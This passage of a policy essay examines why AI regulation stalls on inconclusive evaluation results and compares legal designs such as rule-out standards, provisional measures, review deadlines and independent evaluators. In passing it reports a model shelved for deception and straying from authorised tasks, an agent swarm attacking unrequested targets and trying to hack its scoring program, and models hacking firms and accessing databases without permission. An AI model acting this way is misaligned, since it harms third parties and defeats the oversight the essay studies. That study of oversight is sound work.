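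The rewrite should reduce the pressure that Karnofsky described, because Anthropic can now report a high risk without automatically having to stop, so its reports may be franker. But if nobody has to act on them, they are open to Leicht's objection that warnings without consequences lose their influence.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. In it, Anthropic promises to delay development in some situations, for instance if it has a clear lead in developing an extremely capable model and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

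Anthropic has also had trouble defining what it is testing for. It redefined its threshold for automated AI research in February 2026, then revised it in April and July. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI probably helps to double the pace of progress. In the policy's example, better algorithms and more computing power normally make development nine times more effective in a year, so doubling the pace means two years' progress in one, or a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

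The July revision also specified that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other obstacles slowed it down enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might well continue without accelerating. The choice is defensible, but before the revision, two people who agreed on every measurement could have disagreed about whether the company had reached its own threshold.

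### Laws passed since 2023

According to Anthropic, California, New York and the European Union have started to require developers of frontier AI to write and publish plans for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed SB 1047. New York passed the RAISE Act, and the European Union's AI Act now has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models.

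In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that California's SB 53 is meant to ease the "evidence dilemma" by producing more evidence. Developers design their own safety practices, disclose the evidence behind them, and must report serious incidents. Government bodies can check what developers report. California thus treated uncertainty as a reason to legislate, contrary to the charge that regulators respond to uncertainty with inaction. Singer and colleagues add that Illinois has adopted a similar approach.

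Voluntary policies probably made these laws easier to pass. Karnofsky observed that policymakers care greatly about whether a safety measure is feasible, so it is much easier to require something developers already do. This also helps explain why the laws are modest. In February 2026, he wrote that he did not think any government had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under particular conditions.

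Federal measures have remained voluntary. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that President Trump published an accord on 29 September 2026 signed by six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies accepted internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

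### Models that developers held back

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of an adverse test result stopping a release. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped its plan to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

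Several conditions made this decision easier than most. OpenAI was responding to its own tests, so it did not have to accept an outsider's judgement. Nobody outside the company depended on the model yet, and OpenAI could act without waiting for a government or a competitor. The tests also examined the model's behaviour, which evaluators can observe more directly than the chance that someone will use the model to build a weapon. OpenAI also gave up little, since it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

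Anthropic also slowed down that autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Ball's newsletter article *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) describes his two reasons. The first was that AI systems across the industry had begun to help build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program scoring their performance.

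Neither reason came from a dangerous-capability evaluation. Amodei was responding to a trend inside the companies and to an event that had already happened. Similarly, in drug and chemical regulation, visible harm often prompted action that studies had not, although the AI incident did far less harm than a poisonous medicine.

In November, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep pace. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reported a delay in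 training. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, the company had done something close to what the promise would have required. But the decision was voluntary, so Anthropic can reverse it at any time, and its competitors have no duty to follow it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes a halt to AI development, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but wants an immediate pause in AI research, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

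### Whether unclear results caused the inaction

Unclear results are neither necessary nor sufficient for inaction on AI. Most of the significant adverse findings in the Belfer Center study had no documented response, although they pointed to a danger. But Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and California passed a law while the evidence was still ambiguous. If unclear results contribute to inaction, they must do so in combination with other factors.

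Competition with China is one of the strongest candidate explanations for regulatory inaction. American officials and companies fear that China would overtake the United States if American developers slowed down. A clear test result would not remove this fear, because someone who was certain that a model was dangerous could still argue that it would be worse for a rival to have it first. Lifland, however, thinks some agreement with China is probably unavoidable, because reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, much longer than the American lead would last.

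An agreement would currently be difficult to check. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 releases had published safety results that could be matched to a specific model, and only nine had them by the day of release. The companies may have run other tests privately, but outsiders cannot judge the risk of most of these models because they have no results, rather than because the results are ambiguous.

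The effect of industry lobbying is harder to isolate. Technology companies opposed SB 1047, and industry groups spent money on the November 2026 US midterm elections. But several large developers have adopted safety policies that legislators later turned into law, and Anthropic has campaigned for some regulation. A company can support rules that match its current practice and still resist those that would cost it more. In that case, lobbying would affect how strict a law is more than whether it passes, which fits the record since 2023 fairly well.

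Federal politics probably mattered more than any single evaluation. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that discussion of safety had gained little traction in Washington. The company had expected support for regulation to grow as models crossed successive thresholds, but concluded that this was not happening by itself. An administration that puts growth first will demand stronger evidence before it restricts anything, so an unclear result weakens the case for a law more than it would elsewhere. The European Union acted on much the same research and imposed legal duties on developers.

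The midterms may change this. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the newsletter Transformer, judged that AI had decided few votes, but that groups campaigning for safety had done well and industry-backed ones had done poorly. It thought strong legislation had become much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it. If Congress passes a binding law in 2027 without much improvement in the tests, that would suggest politics was the larger obstacle.

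There is some evidence that clearer results make a difference. Singer and colleagues write that risks which were hypothetical when California passed SB 53 have since been documented. Models have found and exploited unknown weaknesses in software and accessed databases without permission. In the same period, OpenAI shelved a model, Anthropic paused its releases and the White House obtained its accord. But the models also became far more capable that year, and an election was approaching, so nobody can tell how much the better evidence contributed to these actions.

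Almost all of these responses were voluntary. The Belfer Center study found one case of binding action in more than three years. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, a blog post (Vonk, 2026), mentions in passing that the American government had Anthropic's Fable 5 pulled in June 2026. That would be a much stronger measure than the accord, but the post does not establish that a test result was the reason. In the best-documented case, GPT-6.1 Astra, the developer chose to hold back its own model because of a clear adverse result, and no law would have stopped it from releasing the model.

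## Deciding in advance what an unclear result will trigger

Lawmakers who do not want to depend on voluntary decisions like OpenAI's can decide before a test what each possible result will trigger, including an unclear one. A hypothetical case helps compare the ways of doing this.

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model, and the authority would demand stronger safeguards if the model doubled the share of novices who can complete a set of laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. In a trial with 300 people in each group, 30 succeed with the model and 24 without it. The risk ratio is 1.25, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.75 to 2.09. The result is inconclusive because the interval includes both no effect (a ratio of 1) and a doubling (a ratio of 2).

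### Rule-out standards

Under a rule-out standard, safeguards apply unless the evidence excludes a danger of a stated size:

1. The authority chooses a margin, here a doubling, and the task on which to measure it.
2. The developer runs a trial.
3. If the whole confidence interval lies below the margin, the developer may release the model without the safeguards.
4. Otherwise the safeguards apply, whether the model is dangerous or the trial was just too small.

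The imaginary model narrowly fails because the upper end of its interval, 2.09, is above 2. Its developer can accept the safeguards or pay for a larger trial. If a trial twice the size found the same success rates, the interval would end at 1.80 and the developer could remove the safeguards.

The FDA's 2008 rule for diabetes drugs worked this way. In one resulting trial, reported in 2013, 16,492 people took either saxagliptin or a placebo. The hazard ratio for heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart and circulatory disease was 1.00, with a confidence interval from 0.89 to 1.12, so the drug easily met the limit of 1.3. But the saxagliptin group had 27 per cent more hospital admissions for heart failure, an increase that a much smaller trial would probably have missed.

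Such trials are expensive, and a small one can lead to a needless restriction. With 300 people in each group, a model that gave novices no help at all would still fail about 29 per cent of the time through bad luck. A model that really doubled their success would pass only about 2.5 per cent of the time. To give a harmless model a 90 per cent chance of passing, each group needs about

*n* = 2(1 − *p*)(1.96 + 1.28)² / (*p* × (ln *M*)²)

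people, where *p* is the success rate without AI and *M* is the margin. The 1.96 comes from the 95 per cent interval and the 1.28 from the 90 per cent chance of passing. If 8 per cent of novices succeed without AI, as in the imaginary trial, the numbers are as follows.

| Increase that the trial must exclude | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Tripling | about 200 |
| Doubling | about 500 |
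| 50 per cent | about 1,470 |

An easier task makes the trial much cheaper. If 40 per cent of novices could complete the task without AI, about 66 people in each group would be enough to rule out a doubling of that rate with AI. But success at a task that so many beginners can do is a poor guide to who could make a virus, so the authority has to choose the task.

In 2020, the FDA proposed dropping its requirement that every new diabetes drug meet the same limit, because the trials had not found the increase in heart attacks and strokes that it had feared. The rule may have been stricter than necessary for these drugs, although nobody could have known that without the trials.

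### Provisional measures

A provisional measure allows an authority to act while the evidence is incomplete, as long as it keeps looking for more. Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health sets four conditions:

1. The scientific evidence is insufficient for a proper risk assessment.
2. The government bases its measure on the relevant information it has.
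3. It seeks the additional information it needs.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

Japan lost a case over the last two conditions. It required exporters to show separately for each variety of apple, cherry and some other crops that fumigation killed the codling moth. In 1999, the WTO's appeal judges rejected Japan's claim that this rule was provisional, because Japan had not looked for evidence on whether variety made a difference to fumigation and had not reviewed the rule in reasonable time.

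Article 7 of the European Union's 2002 food law similarly lets authorities act when an assessment has identified a possible harm to health but scientific uncertainty persists. The measure must be proportionate, and the time allowed for review depends on the risk and on the kind of evidence missing.

A power of this sort would suit the imaginary model. The authority could require the developer to block detailed virology questions for six months while researchers ran a second trial. The authority would then have to lift the restriction or justify keeping it.

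However, provisional measures can last for decades. In 2003, after losing a WTO case, the EU reclassified its ban on beef from cattle treated with any of five growth hormones as provisional while it sought better evidence. The ban was still in force more than 20 years later.

An expiry date prevents this but may end the protection too soon. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version of a bill in the US House of Representatives. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary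 could renew it only with a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would bear the burden of proof.

Active Site's participants spent eight weeks in the laboratory, so a 45-day order would expire before such a trial ended. The Secretary would also struggle to use this power on the imaginary model, because a ratio of 1.25 with a wide interval is weak evidence of an impending disaster. Unlike the WTO rule, which applies when evidence is insufficient, this bill requires fairly strong evidence from the start, so it is better suited to emergencies than to unclear test results.

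### Deadlines with a stated default

A deadline keeps an authority from putting off its decision forever, but the law also has to specify what happens if the authority misses it. Under American drug law before 1962, for example, a drug could go on sale if the authority missed the deadline.

In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its reviews. A drug still under review stayed off the market, but officials were under pressure to finish on time. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. They also had 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious warning.

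Withdrawals are rare, so the interval for the first figure is wide, from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed some of the data. In 2012, Carpenter and three other colleagues again found that approvals clustered just before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems. Difficult drugs may take longest to review anyway, so the deadlines may not have caused all of the problems. But the finding suggests that a deadline can lead to rushed approvals even when a product stays off the market by default.

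OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026) would combine a deadline with the opposite default. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend safeguards but not block a model. If it missed its deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

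In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) says that whether the plan is sound depends mainly on this clause. The requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. Khan suggests funding CAISI in line with the number of models it must evaluate, or replacing the automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

Suppose CAISI has 60 days to evaluate the imaginary model but needs 90 to finish a second trial. Under OpenAI's default, the developer could release the model on day 61 with the question unresolved. A 45-day extension would give the researchers time to finish. The researchers would also finish if the model had to stay off the market until CAISI reported, but CAISI would have less reason to hurry.

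An extension helps only if the shortage is temporary. If an agency can evaluate ten models a year and developers submit 16, then 12 models are waiting after two years, which is more than a year's work. A developer could also use up the time by supplying information late. To prevent this, the law could start the clock when the developer's file is complete and pause it while the developer owes an answer.

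### A duty to answer findings

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American transport accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot order them. When the Board sends the Secretary of Transportation a recommendation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days, accepting all, part or none of it. The reply must include a timetable for anything accepted and reasons for anything refused. The Board keeps a public record of whether it considers the response acceptable.

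A duty to answer makes a finding hard to ignore, but an official can still reject the remedy because it is expensive. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the Board began recommending automatic systems that stop a train when its driver makes a mistake. Congress made them compulsory on many lines only in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

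OpenAI's blueprint would similarly require developers to publish CAISI's findings and explain how they had responded. This would help with a problem in the Belfer Center's study, which could not distinguish a developer that had quietly repaired a weakness from one that had done nothing.

The developer of the imaginary model would have to explain publicly why it was acceptable to release a model that might double novices' success. The explanation would be more useful if the developer also had to name the result that would change its decision. The developer could still release the model, which Khan considers the plan's weakest point when the risk is a catastrophe, since neither publicity nor a later lawsuit can undo one. Khan also objects that developers would decide what to remove from their public reports, and proposes that a regulator receive the full version to check that nothing important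 is missing.

### Evaluators with access and the right to publish

An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill may see only part of the evidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that developers usually grant access through individual contracts, which let the developers influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see confidential material under strict security, disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change, so a result for one version of a model could not serve as clearance for the next.

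Two developers gave outside evaluators more access in autumn 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to the METR staff's reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

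In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the incidents of July 2026 show why outsiders need this access. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had hacked three other firms months earlier, after a contractor mistakenly gave a test environment internet access. Nobody had noticed at the time, and the public learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic chose to disclose them. Evaluators inside the company might also have missed them, but could have searched the records without waiting for Anthropic.

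Evaluators could use the same access to investigate the imaginary model's unclear result. They could read participants' conversations with the model, as researchers did after the Active Site trial, and find out whether bad advice or poor laboratory skills had held people back. If bad advice was the main obstacle, the next version might help novices far more, and the evaluators could publish that conclusion even if the developer disagreed. But the developer would still decide whether to release the model.

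Both arrangements are voluntary, so an evaluator that hopes to keep its access has a reason to soften its criticism. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, therefore wants the law to require independent monitors at every company (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

### The proposals in Congress

During 2026, American legislators moved from voluntary testing towards a power to block models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a June draft by Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan that became the FRONTIER Act. Preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of models that fail their tests.

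Senators were negotiating a similar power by September. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would let companies go to court to challenge a decision to block a model, and that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

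Two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wanted a vote on a federal programme to assess AI systems. They wrote that recent attacks by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger to computer networks. But Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the Speaker of the House did not plan to act before the election and had warned against smothering innovation. The sponsors thought the evidence was already clear, and the obstacle was political.

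In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework that called for federal standards and "continuous" testing by the government and outside groups. It contained no bill text and left penalties for later, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three detailed proposals were under consideration by 4 December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

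| Proposal | Who would test | What would happen before release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | CAISI evaluates the model but cannot block it |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs the government's approval |
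| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |

The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, would change the default most. If nobody decided, the imaginary model would stay off the market, as a new medicine does. Under the FRONTIER Act it would probably go on sale, because an unclear result is a poor basis for calling a model dangerous. Under the SAFE AI Act, the standards would stop the model if they required developers to rule out a doubling, but would let it through if they required evidence of a doubling before blocking a model.

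None of these proposals is law. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, including one Republican. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### Temptation, overreach and empty offices

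When a rule has expensive consequences, assessors have a reason to conclude that it does not apply. Holden Karnofsky described this pressure at Anthropic. It can affect even honest assessors, because there are often several defensible ways to score a test. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30 per cent chance of passing under any one scoring method, and the assessor can choose among four independent methods after seeing the results. The chance that the model passes under at least one of them is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. Fixing the method in advance keeps the chance at 30 per cent. It also helps if the people who score the test do not bear the expense of a bad result, or if funding is already in place to deal with one, as the US Treasury had arranged for the bank stress test of 2009.

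Smaller consequences also reduce the temptation, and they are the best answer to the worry about needless restriction. If a model that fails a rule-out test has to refuse detailed questions about dangerous viruses, a 29 per cent chance of imposing this on a harmless model may be acceptable, though some biologists will lose a useful tool. The same error rate would be very hard to defend if failure meant a permanent ban. A law could therefore require a modest safeguard after an unclear result and allow regulators to block a model only after an adverse one.

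Staffing is harder to solve by careful drafting. Khan estimates that the June House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. Running the tests is comparatively cheap, but the agency would have to compete with AI companies for experts and build computer systems that can handle classified information. There is also no agreed way to measure two of the main dangers in OpenAI's blueprint, AI that speeds up its own development and loss of control over a model.

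The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private verifiers instead of just funding CAISI, because the tests do not exist yet. Competition among verifiers might produce better tests, but until it does, private firms would lack tests just as the government does. Khan points out that few qualified auditors exist, and that with only about five frontier developers, government staff could assess the models directly. This might be faster, and the evaluators would not work for the companies they assessed, though either route would probably draw on people who had worked at those companies.

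The order in which the parts of a law take effect also matters. If Congress overrode state laws before CAISI could do its work, neither level of government would supervise developers effectively. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing their own new duties on catastrophic risk, while the December proposals leave stronger state laws in place. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately. The delay would give the regulator time to hire staff and develop tests, but Hashim and colleagues call it the bill's biggest problem because developers are likely to release several more generations of models before then.
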